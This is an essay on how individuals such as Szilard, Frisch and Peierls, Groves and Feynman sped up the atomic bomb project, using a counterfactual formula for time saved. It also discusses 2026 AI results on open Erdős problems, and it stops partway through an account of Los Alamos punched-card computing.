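# Insight, calculation, persistence, advocacy and management: how exceptional individuals speed up technology projects

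## What it means to say that one person sped up a project

Historians and biographers often credit a single engineer, physicist or administrator with bringing an invention forward by months or years, usually without saying much about what would have happened otherwise. The atomic bomb is among the best-documented cases. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Toby Ord (2022) concluded that many individuals appeared to have a dramatic effect on its development, potentially moving the date of a working bomb by "up to a year or more". The United States had a usable weapon six and a half years after the discovery of fission, so a year is about 15 per cent of that time.

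Ord looked for anyone who changed the date of the atomic bomb, its odds of success or its use. He names sixteen people, not counting two friends who helped the first of them, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard. Lyman Briggs, who ran the committee in charge of early American uranium research, is included because he slowed the work down. John Cairncross and Klaus Fuchs passed secrets to the Soviet Union, and Harry Truman decided to use the bomb on Japan. Ord doesn't estimate how much any one of them changed the date.

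He acknowledges that the list is subjective, and that nobody can know for sure what would have happened if these people had acted differently. He also says the list is presumably biased towards people whose actions were easy to observe, and that it favours those who turned out to have large effects, so it doesn't show how much influence a dedicated person could have expected beforehand. Both biases would lead a reader to overrate what one able person can usually do. The claim is still worth testing, but the people on the list did quite different things, only some of which obviously depended on intelligence.

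### Five types of contribution

The contributions that save time fall into five types.

- Conceptual insight is seeing that something is possible, or by what principle, before others do. Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, five years before the discovery of fission.
- Calculation is working through well-defined computation, and the quantity that matters is throughput, the amount done per unit of time. When American physicists worried in 1942 that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, they did the sums at once and satisfied themselves that it would not.
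- Persistence is continuing to work on an idea after the responsible authorities have rejected or ignored it, as Frank Whittle did with the jet engine in Britain.
- Advocacy is getting those who control money and priority to commit them, as Mark Oliphant did when he flew to the United States to ask why nobody had acted on British findings about the bomb.
- Project management is choosing, ordering and coordinating the work of many people once somebody has committed the resources. Leslie Groves, an army officer, did this for the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme in its last three years.

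One person often makes several of these contributions. Ernest Lawrence developed the cyclotron, a particle accelerator, adapted it to separate uranium isotopes, and also pressed in Washington for a faster programme. Such overlap is to be expected, because the first person to see a possibility is for a while the only one with a reason to argue for it, and technical success makes others more willing to listen. But each contribution has to be assessed separately, because some would have been easier to replace than others. Somebody else might have had the same idea within weeks even if nobody else could have got the same meeting with a minister, or the reverse might be true.

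Ord divides what a project needs more coarsely, into "insight", the sudden progress that highly talented individuals can produce, and "grind", the steady progress that comes from large amounts of money or lower-skilled labour. Scientific work made up only 8 per cent of the Manhattan Project's cost, but he warns that dollars understate the difficulty of the parts that needed insight, since good scientists were scarce at any price. Advocacy and management fit neither category well. Ord treats them as resources embodied in particular individuals, and he suggests that the most important may have been the leadership and management of Groves and of Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory. If he is right, it is doubtful that intelligence alone accounts for the year.

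### Time saved, slack and the critical path

The time a person saved is how much later the project would have finished if that person had been absent and the next available person or group had done the work. The substitute is that next person or group, together with the date they would have done it. Comparing the person with nobody would be useless because a project never finishes without a necessary step, so everyone who contributed to such a step would get credit for the whole project.

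Three dates are enough for a first estimate. Let *a* be the date at which the person finishes a step, *b* the date at which the substitute would have finished it, and *r* the date at which everything else that the step needs, before it can be of use, is ready. Work can move on only when both are in hand, so

time saved = max(*b*, *r*) − max(*a*, *r*).

Suppose a gifted engineer finishes the design of a new pump in month 4 of a project, and her most capable colleague would have needed until month 10. The pump requires an alloy that no foundry can cast until month 14. Construction starts in month 14 with or without her, so the formula gives 14 − 14 = 0. Her design waits ten months for the alloy. This waiting time is called slack, and finishing a step early doesn't speed up the project if the step has enough of it.

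Now suppose the foundry was ready in month 3. Construction starts in month 4 with her and in month 10 without her, so she saves the full six months. If the foundry had been ready in month 7, she would have saved three. The engineer and the design are the same in both cases, and the saving differs only because of when the foundry was ready, which she had nothing to do with.

The speedup is negative if a substitute would have been quicker. Briggs is the obvious candidate for someone who slowed a project down, since according to Ord he kept a crucial British report from American scientists for five months. If nobody else would have done the work within any period that matters, the speedup has no finite value, and it is more honest to say that the person changed whether the project succeeded than to invent a number of years.

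Treating *r* as fixed is a simplification, because it may depend on the person. For example, a convincing early design might persuade the company to pay for the foundry sooner. The world without her then has a later date, *r*′, and the time saved becomes max(*b*, *r*′) − max(*a*, *r*). Advocacy saves time almost entirely in this way. It brings forward the money and materials that the technical steps depend on, but doesn't complete any of those steps.

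Saving time on one step may not shorten the whole project. A project consists of chains of steps, in which each step must wait for the one before it. The longest chain, called the critical path, determines when the project finishes. Shortening the critical path makes the project finish sooner only until another chain becomes the longest. If the critical path takes thirty months and the next longest chain takes twenty-seven, someone who cuts six months from the critical path shortens the project by only three.

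Ord drew the prerequisites of the atomic bomb as a nested diagram. Boxes stacked vertically are joined by "and", since the bomb needed the basic concepts, major political commitment and the development work. Boxes side by side are joined by "or" and show alternative routes. The development work could lead to a uranium bomb or a plutonium bomb, and there were several ways to get the material for each. Ord points out that the diagram leaves out the order of the steps and subtler links between them, such as the use of reactors to understand uranium well enough to build the uranium bomb. The diagram grades the boxes by difficulty but gives no dates, so it can't show the critical path.

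If there is another route to the same goal, it limits how much time a person working on the original route can save. If the alternative would have delivered at date *c*, the person saved at most *c* − *a*, even if a human substitute would have taken much longer. The Americans pursued the uranium and plutonium bombs in parallel and had both ready for deployment within three days of each other. So a person whose work affected only one of the two moved the date of the first usable bomb by three days at most, or by about three weeks if one counts the test of a plutonium device in July 1945. This limit applies to the chemist George Kistiakowsky, whose work on the plutonium bomb Ord calls essential. His work was essential to that bomb and affected how many bombs could be built, since the estimate shortly after the war was six uranium bombs a year and ten to twelve plutonium ones.

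An alternative route is of little use, however, if nobody is working on it. German physicists measured the properties of graphite wrongly, gave it up as a reactor material and never discovered the mistake. They had to rely on heavy water, mainly from a Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Ord thinks the measurement should not have been very hard to get right. A merely competent person who repeated it might have saved the German programme a good deal of time.

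The time saved by different people also can't be added together. If a step needs two people and losing either would delay it by six months, each is credited with saving the same six months. If either could have done it alone just as quickly, neither saved any time, even though losing both would have caused a long delay. So even if we know that several people each sped up a project by a year, we can't infer how much time they saved together.

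### Ability or position

Even if one person did save a project months, the reason may have been status or institutional position rather than the quality of anyone's thinking. Status is the weight others give to a person's word because of reputation, regardless of what the person says. Institutional position is an office or relationship that carries access, budget or the power to give orders. Eminent scientists often have plenty of both by the time anyone writes their history, and separating these advantages from ability takes two tests.

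The ability test is to estimate how much later the work would have finished if someone of ordinary competence for the post had had the same office, contacts and budget. The position test is to consider whether anything would have happened if an unknown person had put forward the same calculation or proposal, word for word.

Comparisons that isolate ability or position are rare. The American effort had made very slow progress under Briggs, but in the month Groves took over it also received top priority, and it spent more than a hundred times as much in the next three years as in the previous three. This makes the effect of Groves's ability hard to separate from the effect of the priority and money. The British report offers a comparison for the position test. It lay unread in Briggs's files until Oliphant put its findings to Lawrence in person. A contribution can also depend on both ability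 and position, since a good argument and access to decision-makers may each achieve nothing without the other.

"More ability" is ambiguous too. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways in which a mind might far surpass human ones, summarised in the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5*. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and is especially good at tasks that divide into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all. Pablo and Leo define it, in the Effective Altruism Forum encyclopedia entry *Quality superintelligence*, as at least as fast as a typical human mind but qualitatively much more intelligent. In the reading guide's analogy, one baker can be better than another by baking a cake faster,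 baking more cakes or baking better ones. Intelligence per mind corresponds to baking better cakes, because it is the quality of a single thinker's thought, as distinct from the thinker's speed and the number of thinkers.

These differences affect the dates. *Superintelligence 5* notes that someone who thinks ten times as fast will find a fact on the internet about ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching side by side will find it only a little sooner than one. More minds help when the work can be divided and keeping everyone informed takes little effort. A faster mind avoids both problems. It brings *a* forward but may leave *r* unchanged. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reproduces Bostrom's example of a mind running at ten thousand times human speed, which could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon but would see a dropped teacup take several hours to fall to the carpet.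 In the pump example, such a mind would still have to wait for the foundry.

Someone who thinks better might avoid the foundry by finding a design that needs no new alloy. A fast mind or a large team might also find that design with enough searching, and Bostrom allows that each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others. It is far from obvious what multiplying the quality of thought by ten would mean. The historical evidence on quality consists of comparisons between people, who differ from their colleagues in quality of thought and perhaps somewhat in speed, but only within the human range.

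### What counterfactual history can support

Every estimate of time saved depends on *b*, the date of something that did not happen. Anyone who credits Groves with speeding up the bomb is already reasoning counterfactually. Some historians distrust such reasoning, but Schatzberg (2014), in *Counterfactual History and the History of Technology*, calls it an essential tool for historians of technology and a guard against determinism. He does doubt that "counterfactual history" exists as a separate kind of history.

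Determinists usually appeal to multiple discovery, arguing that if several people independently found the same thing, the one who got the credit was dispensable. The economic historian Joel Mokyr counters in *King Kong and Cold Fusion* (2001), later a chapter of *Unmaking the West*, that multiple inventions show only that an invention was highly probable given the existing state of knowledge. Chance also affects whether that knowledge emerges at all, whether anyone turns it into a technique and whether a society then adopts it. How probable the outcome was also depends on where one starts counting, since ten steps in a row, each 95 per cent probable, have only a 60 per cent chance of all succeeding.

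An event can be bound to happen and still happen very late, which matters for claims about months and years. Writing about Columbus, Mokyr finds it reasonable to think that the discovery of America was inevitable given fifteenth-century ships and European greed, but not that its precise timing was.

Anaesthesia is his best example. Chemists first made ether in 1540, and in 1799 Humphry Davy suggested that nitrous oxide might be useful in surgery. Crawford Long was the first surgeon to operate under ether, in 1842, but the technique needed no new science, and Mokyr thinks it could have come a century sooner. In the formula, *r* had long since passed and the whole delay lay in *a*. Others soon followed Long: Horace Wells used nitrous oxide in 1844, William Morton used ether in 1846 and James Simpson took up chloroform in 1847. Someone who had thought of anaesthesia in 1750 would have saved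 about ninety years, but without any one of these men it would have come a few years later at most, provided the later ones did not depend on the earlier.

Mokyr also argues that a historian can suppose a rare event did not occur, but cannot persuasively put a different rare event in its place, since there is no way to choose among the many that were equally unlikely. The same limit applies to imagining a substitute for a very unusual person. If a rival independently did the same thing a little later, *b* is a recorded date and the estimate is fairly solid. If another country's programme lacked the person, its delay gives a rough idea. The atomic bomb is unusually helpful here because all five major powers of the Second World War attempted one, though their programmes also differed in money, priority and security from bombing, so the comparison stays rough. Without either kind of evidence,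 *b* is a guess, and the time saved should be given as a range.

Two biases distort that guess in opposite directions. As Mokyr observes, techniques that did appear seem more plausible in hindsight than those that did not. This makes the substitute look closer than it was. But rivals who hear that someone else has finished often stop work and leave little evidence for a biographer to find, so the winner seems to have had less competition than he did.

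## Conceptual insight: seeing what is possible before others do

When people credit a genius with bringing an invention forward, they are usually thinking of insight. Insights are also fairly easy to date, because patents, letters and memoranda often record when somebody first had an idea, and occasionally when a second person had it independently. Nuclear history has many such records, and in them the first person's lead over the second ranges from about a week to several years.

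### Szilard and the chain reaction

In the autumn of 1933 Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of a lecture in which Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed atomic power as moonshine. The dismissal irritated Szilard, who by his own account had never worked in nuclear physics. As he crossed a London street, it occurred to him that an element that released two neutrons for each one it absorbed could sustain a chain reaction. Ord notes some dispute about the exact day and about how clear the idea was to Szilard at first, but nobody is known to have had it earlier.

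The Soviet physicist Lev Landau had the same idea in 1934. Neither man could do much with it, because no one knew of a suitable element until Otto Hahn discovered fission in uranium in December 1938. With *a* at 1933, *b* at 1934 and *r* at the end of 1938, the time saved is zero. Even if we leave Landau out because he made little of his idea, Szilard's lead of more than five years sped up the physics by a week or so at most. Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each saw the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week of the news of fission becoming public in January 1939.

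He did try to bring *r* forward by experimenting to find a suitable element, but without knowing about fission he had little to guide him. The discovery of fission was itself an insight, and it came late. Fermi's team had been splitting uranium nuclei since 1934 but believed they were making new, heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the nuclei might be breaking up, but she offered no proof and her paper had little influence. Someone who had taken her seriously and done the chemistry could have discovered fission up to four years earlier, and Szilard's idea would then have been useful almost at once.

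The early start did give Szilard time to think about consequences. He applied for a patent in 1934 and assigned it to the British Admiralty in 1936 to keep it secret, though Ord finds that the patent made very little difference. In 1939 he understood sooner than most what fission implied. He pressed other physicists for secrecy and helped draft the letter that Einstein sent to President Roosevelt, and any time he saved that year came from this persuasion.

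### Frisch and Peierls ask a different question

Early estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb were discouraging. In May 1939 Francis Perrin, an associate of Joliot-Curie, published an estimate of tens of tons. Physicists also tended to assume that a bomb would use slow neutrons, which uranium absorbs more readily, but such a bomb would have fizzled.

In February 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, asked how much of the rare isotope uranium-235, in relatively pure form, a bomb relying on fast neutrons would need. They concluded that "something like a pound or two" would be enough and set out the case in a secret memorandum to the British government.

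Their number was far too low. The Hiroshima bomb contained more than ten times the amount that the memorandum proposed, although Ord points out that it would have worked with less. But Perrin's estimate had been thousands of times larger than theirs, so even after a tenfold correction the bomb remained practical. A rough estimate was enough for the British government to decide whether to investigate. The MAUD report, which came out of that investigation, also put the cost of a uranium plant far too low, at less than a fortieth of what the American plants eventually cost. An accurate figure could well have frightened people off.

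The memorandum plausibly saved a year or more, but nobody can put a firm upper limit on the saving or say who in Britain would have thought of the idea next. The American programme did not consider a fast-neutron bomb for about two years, until the British explained it in 1941. The German programme apparently never considered one, and only the Soviet programme is definitely known to have worked it out as well. So *b* for the Americans lies somewhere after 1941. The memorandum also affected *r*, since British results helped to win the American commitment of 1942. Ord thinks it very unlikely that the United States would have had a bomb during the war without British help. Groves once called this help "helpful but not vital", but he also said that without it there would probably have been no bomb to drop on Hiroshima. These judgements cover everything the British did, including taking the message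 to the United States.

Frisch later called the idea "reasonably obvious" and assumed that some German scientists had had it too. He was apparently wrong about that, which suggests that discoverers may not estimate *b* reliably. The American case suggests that insight takes more than intelligence. Fermi, Szilard and Lawrence were all in the United States, and it is hard to believe that they could not have done the calculation. According to Ord, the Americans missed the idea because they assumed slow neutrons would be better and never really questioned this.

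### The hydrogen bomb

American physicists began to consider a hydrogen (fusion) bomb in the summer of 1942. Edward Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam came up with the idea that made one workable only in 1951, and the first full test followed in 1952. Ulam's hand calculations had helped to discredit the earlier approach, but how much credit each man deserves for the new idea is still disputed. The idea was presumably hard to find, since it took Los Alamos nine years, although the laboratory worked on the problem only intermittently.

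Soviet physicists reached an equivalent idea by about 1954. Their 1953 test had drawn most of its power from fission, and they tested what Ord calls their first true fusion bomb in 1955. The British bomb came in 1957. If the rival programmes indicate how long others would have taken, Teller and Ulam were about three years ahead of the Soviet Union and five ahead of Britain.

Both figures need adjusting in two opposite ways. Without Teller and Ulam, a colleague at Los Alamos with the same data and the same failed design might well have had the idea next, perhaps within months instead of years. But Soviet and British physicists knew after 1952 that somebody had succeeded, an advantage that an American substitute would not have had in 1951.

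Spying distorts the comparison less than it does for the fission bomb, where it is commonly estimated to have advanced the Soviet programme by one to two years. Klaus Fuchs, the most valuable of the Soviet spies, left Los Alamos in 1946 and was in a British prison by 1951, so he could not have passed on the new idea. The effect of knowing that a bomb had worked is harder to discount. Ord regards the fact that atomic weapons were feasible as one of the most important secrets of the war, because governments hesitated to spend heavily on something that might prove impossible, and the Soviet government expanded its programme immediately after Hiroshima. But knowing that something can be done does not always reveal how to do it. France tested a fission bomb in 1960, when three countries had already tested fusion bombs, and needed another eight years to produce a fusion bomb. China needed three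 years to make the same step, and the United States, which had no one to follow, took seven. These intervals don't measure insight alone, but they show that knowing a solution exists can give only a small head start.

### Multiple discovery

The classic evidence on multiple discovery comes from sociologists. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and the theory of natural selection. In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), Robert Merton argued that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science and that apparently unique discoveries are the exceptions that need explaining.

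Merton found that the greatest scientists took part in a great many multiples, which are discoveries made independently by two or more people. Lord Kelvin, for instance, was involved in at least 32. Merton still saw a role for genius. On this view, a genius does the work of many lesser scientists, each of whom would have made one of the discoveries a little later. If so, Kelvin saved time by making many discoveries a little early, and a large enough group of ordinary physicists could have done most of what he did.

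A list of multiples can't show how common they are, because it leaves out discoveries made only once. Peacetime scientists also read the same journals, so two of them may reach the same result because someone else has just published the step before it. The wartime bomb programmes offer a better test because secrecy at least partly cut them off from one another. The dates below come from Ord's account.

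| Idea | First programme to have it | Reached it independently | Learned it from others or missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor layout efficient enough for natural uranium | United States, July 1939 | Germany, first tried in February 1945 | Soviet Union, corrected after spying in 1943 |
| Fast-neutron uranium bomb | Britain, February 1940 | Soviet Union | United States, told in 1941; Germany, apparently never |
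| Plutonium bomb | United States, May 1940 | Germany, July 1940; Britain, early 1941 | Soviet Union, through spying in 1943 |

The plutonium bomb fits the sociologists' picture well, since three programmes reached the idea in less than a year. The reactor layout is quite different, because German physicists took more than five years longer than Szilard to try it. That delay may have contributed to their programme losing its priority. Within the United States, though, Szilard had a close rival in Fermi, who independently saw in the same month that the obvious layout was a poor one.

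The Soviet experience with reactors shows that a small hint may be enough to prompt an insight. In 1940 Soviet physicists considered only the obvious layout, calculated that it required enriched uranium, and concluded that reactors were out of reach. When spies reported in 1943 that the Americans and British were using natural uranium, the physicists reconsidered and found the better arrangement almost immediately. American and Soviet teams made a similar mistake with centrifuges for separating isotopes, settling on a basic design too early, adjusting it repeatedly and then giving up. After the war, small groups made centrifuges work with relatively minor innovations. Ord thinks these steps were not very difficult in themselves, and that the setback came from never rechecking an early assumption.

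Some discoveries, such as general relativity, are harder to fit into Merton's scheme. Einstein himself thought that special relativity had been ripe for discovery in 1905, when Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré already had much of the mathematics. In the case of general relativity, David Hilbert competed with Einstein for the final equations in 1915, so someone else was close to the last step. But Hilbert was building on a principle that Einstein had proposed in 1907 and on the idea of curved spacetime that Einstein and Marcel Grossmann had published in 1913. It is hard to name anyone else who was approaching those earlier steps independently. Einstein may have brought the theory forward by decades, but this is a guess.

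Having an idea long before others do does not necessarily save much time. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, and several botanists rediscovered them in 1900. So few people had used his paper in the meantime that genetics began at roughly the time it would have without him. Mendel and Szilard both had their ideas long before anything else needed to develop them was ready. The larger savings seem to come when everything needed is already available but nobody has asked the right question, as with the fast-neutron bomb.

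### Does insight increase with ability?

The people in these cases were very able, but the cases can't show whether even more able people would have had the ideas sooner. Testing that would require measuring people's ability before their achievements.

Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, followed all 4,710 people who last competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000, and compared their scores with their doctorates, publications, citations and honours in mathematics. In the Olympiad, each country enters up to six school pupils, who try to solve six hard problems for a maximum of 42 points. Each additional point was associated with a 1 percentage point higher chance of a mathematics doctorate, 2.6 per cent more publications, 4.3 per cent more citations and a 0.03 percentage point higher chance of a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics.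 Points on the harder problems were more predictive than points on the easier ones.

An extra 11 points, one standard deviation in the sample, corresponds to about 29 per cent more publications. It also corresponds to an extra third of a percentage point in the chance of a Fields Medal, which is a large increase because only 0.2 per cent of all participants won one. Olympiad gold medallists were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as people with doctorates from the ten leading mathematics departments. That ratio is imprecise because it is based on very few winners, but it agrees with the general pattern.

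Opportunity mattered about as much as talent. Participants from low-income countries produced 34 per cent fewer publications and received 56 per cent fewer citations than people from rich countries with the same score. The gap in publications and the gap in citations are each equivalent to about 13 Olympiad points, more than a standard deviation of measured talent. Participants from low-income countries were also 16 percentage points less likely to take a doctorate in mathematics. Agarwal and Gaule can't say how much of this is due to poorer universities and lack of money. Participants from poor countries may have trained harder for the competition, so that the same score reflects less ability, or they may have cared less about mathematics for its own sake. If they had taken their talent elsewhere, one might expect to find more of them in other academic fields or in visible industry jobs,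 but Agarwal and Gaule did not.

Philippe Aghion and colleagues also found a large role for ability in a study of inventors in Finland. According to the passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The social origins of inventors* (2017), IQ accounted for 66 per cent of the variation that their model captured in who became an inventor, and parental education for 16 per cent. For doctors and lawyers, parental education was the main factor. The 66 per cent is a share of what the model explained, not of all the differences between people. Agarwal and Gaule describe the underlying correlation between IQ, measured in an army entrance exam, and becoming an inventor as significant but relatively weak. Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues put more emphasis on parents in *2022 Klein Lecture Parental Education and Invention*, a later study of 1.45 million Finns. The link between parental income and invention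 shrank greatly once they accounted for parental education.

Differences in ability seem to matter even at very high levels. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley began in the United States in 1971, has followed people who did exceptionally well on a university entrance test at about the age of 12 or 13. Within the top 1 per cent, those in the highest quarter went on to earn more doctorates and patents than those in the lowest quarter.

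So insight, or at least recognised achievement, seems to rise with ability as far up as anyone has measured. Extrapolating much further would be rash, because IQ only ranks people against each other and an Olympiad score can't exceed 42. Prizes can also exaggerate how steeply discoveries rise with ability, because some are limited in number. Mathematicians award at most four Fields Medals every four years, and they would award no more if every candidate became twice as good.

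More importantly for claims about time saved, none of these studies estimated how many months or years later a result would have come without the person who found it. They also did not test the ability that Frisch and Peierls showed. Olympiad problems are guaranteed to have a solution, and as Agarwal and Gaule acknowledge, research also requires people to form concepts and hypotheses.

### AI systems on open problems

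Researchers can give the same problem to different AI systems, which is almost impossible to do with historical figures. AI systems have already reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad, and in 2026 researchers began trying them on questions that no human had answered.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) assembled 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of such problems, chose them for their interest and difficulty from the 652 still open. To solve one, an AI model must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

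*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, reports a test of five models, each given the same number of attempts and the same budget. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra did not win by trying more often, but its margin is thin. The test may also miss some insight because it requires proofs in Lean. For an earlier AI result on an Erdős problem, the ordinary proof took 18 pages and the Lean version 1.2 million lines. A model could have the right idea and use up its budget while writing the proof.

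Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets and in varying set-ups. The results are the best available evidence on whether persistence can substitute for better thinking. Astra solved the original two problems on every attempt (six of six and four of four). It also solved three new ones, though only on some attempts, and each of those solutions cost more than $300. It solved none of the remaining problems in 172 attempts. The computing cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run, so spending about eleven times as much raised the number of problems solved from two to five.

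All 14 of Astra's successes came from its 20 attempts on five problems, and its 172 attempts on the others all failed. If every problem had been open to a lucky guess, the successes would have been spread more widely. Repetition and longer runs helped with problems at the edge of Astra's ability but had no visible effect on those beyond it, at least with two to five attempts per problem. Nobody has published results from giving one problem a hundred attempts or a budget of $100,000.

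A different model soon solved some of the harder problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 had solutions by 29 October 2026, 12 more than Astra had solved in Epoch AI's tests. Many came from 722 manuscripts that an unreleased OpenAI model had produced and OpenAI had published on 6 October. The gain seems to come from better thinking, but the comparison is not controlled, because Epoch AI's count includes solutions from any source, human or machine, and OpenAI's model did not have to work within Epoch AI's limits.

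The available evidence does not suggest that OpenAI made enormous numbers of attempts at a few favourite problems. The company posed roughly 4,000 problems and published 372 families of related results, so if each family answers one problem, the model produced something publishable for about one in eleven. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reported that most results came from a single fixed procedure and used on average about three hours' worth of ChatGPT Pro thinking. That average covers only the successes, though, and outsiders can't repeat the experiment because OpenAI did not release the prompts.

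Choosing the right question is hard for people, and it is now a difficulty with AI too. In August OpenAI announced that its model Astra had made ten advances on open problems. According to thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, other people then gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable one of these problems, whether non-sofic groups exist, and both models proved that they do. He thinks that often the only barrier to a result is that nobody has asked a model to work on it. This closely resembles the case of the Soviet reactor physicists, since both times news of someone else's success was enough to get capable thinkers to look again. One AI system may therefore be replaceable by another already in use, and Astra may have brought this result forward by only weeks.

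Some of what the models have done goes beyond picking up neglected questions. Quanta Magazine described an AI solution to an Erdős problem that drew on a branch of mathematics no one had successfully applied to it before. Within days, related techniques had solved other important problems. This is closer to full insight, and the speed with which others used it suggests that little time was wasted in following it up. No one knows whether human mathematicians would have made the connection in one year or thirty. Mathematicians are taking up the tools quickly. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging AI rose from 4 per cent in April 2026 to 25 per cent in August, with 6 per cent crediting it with a substantial research contribution.

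A proof doesn't save people time until they can rely on it, so *r* should now include checking. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) reports that 162 of the 722 manuscripts had proofs verified in Lean. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, citing the website Retraction Watch, reports that a company representative said OpenAI had published about half the results without full verification. Within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Even after a Lean check, mathematicians still have to judge whether the formal statement is the one they cared about and whether the argument is clear enough to build on. Specialists ordinarily take months or years to review major results in mathematics, and OpenAI released several hundred of them on a single day.

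## Calculation: doing more arithmetic in less time

When the Los Alamos laboratory opened in 1943, its physicists knew many of the questions they had to answer about the bomb but could not answer them fast enough. They could not settle most of them by experiment, because they had hardly any uranium-235 or plutonium, and the equations were too complicated to solve exactly. In a history of the laboratory's early computing, Los Alamos Science (1983) explained that numerical solutions were the only way to make progress. A numerical solution replaces an equation with a long series of additions and multiplications, so the laboratory had reason to want more arithmetic done per day.

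### Dividing up the work

In the 1940s a "computer" was usually a person who did calculations by hand. The physicists Stanley Frankel and Eldred Nelson ran a group of them at Berkeley in 1942 and concluded that a bomb would need up to six times as much material as some earlier estimates had suggested. At Los Alamos they started again with electromechanical desk calculators and about a dozen volunteers, many of them married to scientists. The group grew to 25 people, about half of them from the Women's Army Corps, and became the largest in the Theoretical Division (Lewis, 2021, *Trinity by the Numbers*).

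Mary Frankel, the first supervisor of the Los Alamos computing group, broke each problem into steps simple enough to hand out. *The Los Alamos Computing Facility During the Manhattan Project* (Archer, 2021) illustrates her method with the average of two numbers. Her sheet would have a row for the first number and where to find it, a row for the second, a row for their sum and a row for half the sum. Five or six people could work on different parts of the same problem at once, and most problems took from part of a day to a few days. The group did the more important calculations twice to catch mistakes.

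By late 1943 the group was falling behind on calculations for the gun-type bomb, the kind later dropped on Hiroshima. Housing was scarce, so the laboratory could not simply recruit more people. Dana Mitchell, who handled procurement, knew that astronomers at Columbia University were using IBM punched-card machines, which businesses used for their accounts. He thought the machines could cut a calculation from many months to a few weeks. By the time machines arrived at the laboratory on 4 April 1944, it had decided to use them for implosion, the method behind the plutonium bomb.

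Each machine did only a few kinds of operation. A multiplier read two numbers from a card and punched their product. In Archer's example, averaging two numbers took 11 operations on three machines, and somebody had to carry the cards between them. In an implosion simulation, a deck of cards held the state of the bomb at one instant. About a dozen machine steps advanced that state by a small interval of time, and then the deck went through the machines again.

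Before the machines arrived, Frankel, Nelson and the physicist Richard Feynman tested the procedure on the hand-computing group. Each person did only one operation, such as adding or multiplying, and passed the result to the next person on an index card. Feynman, in *Los Alamos From Below*, recalled some thirty years later that this was much faster than having everyone do every step, and as fast as the IBM machines were supposed to be. When the machines were running, he had them race the group. The two were nearly level for a couple of days, until the people tired. At first, the machines' main advantage was that they could run three shifts a day.

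Naomi Livesay, a mathematician, was the only person at Los Alamos with formal training in operating these machines. She wired their control boards and trained the operators, and work on implosion began about a week after the machines arrived. Her most likely substitute was Frankel, who taught himself to program them. If he could have done her job alone, Livesay probably saved weeks at the start, and she also left him more time for his other work.

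### Feynman's nine problems

Most of the operators were soldiers with some technical background. Feynman took over supervising them in January 1945, after Frankel had become more interested in experimenting with the machines than in getting results. By Feynman's account, the group had finished only three problems in nine months, and nobody had told the operators what the numbers meant. After Oppenheimer got permission from the security officers, Feynman gave them a lecture on what they were calculating and why. They then began to invent better procedures and to work at night without supervision, and they finished nine problems in three months. On Feynman's figures this was nine times as fast, though he calls it nearly ten.

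Those figures are Feynman's recollection, and later historians give different ones. Lewis counts eight implosion problems finished by the end of 1944, about nine months after the machines arrived. Archer gives an early rate of less than one a month, then 12 problems in the four months from April to July 1945. Feynman's later rate of three a month therefore looks right, but his earlier figure looks too low. An increase from eight problems in nine months to 12 in four makes the later rate about 3.4 times the earlier one. *Computing at LASL in the 1940s and 1950s* (Lazarus, Voorhees and colleagues, 1978) also gives nine problems in three months, but it cites Feynman's talk elsewhere, so this may not be independent confirmation.

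Even 3.4 may overstate the lecture's effect. Archer thinks Feynman probably gave it in April 1945, because the group had finished no simulations in March. Starting the comparison from a bad month exaggerates the improvement, and some of the problems finished in April may have been well under way before the lecture.

The most important change in 1945 was in scheduling. While a deck of cards was in one machine, the others stood idle, so the operators gave each problem cards of a different colour and ran two or three problems at the same time. If they usually kept three going, this could account for most of the gain. IBM had also built special multipliers for Los Alamos, three of which could multiply three numbers at once and two of which could also divide, but the laboratory had been using them since November 1944, so faster machines don't explain the jump.

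Running problems side by side increases output without necessarily producing any one answer sooner. The average time a problem takes is the number in progress divided by the number finished per month. Eight problems run one at a time took nine months, or about five weeks each. When two or three ran at once, three were finished each month, and each took between three weeks and a month. Output more than tripled, but someone waiting for a particular answer got it only one or two weeks sooner.

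This became a difficulty shortly before the first test, in July 1945. The physicist Robert Christy wanted a prediction, within about a month, of how much energy the laboratory's chosen design would release. He had seen the group finish a problem every two or three weeks and assumed that each one took that long. Feynman told him it was impossible, then asked the operators whether they could do it if they put everything else aside.

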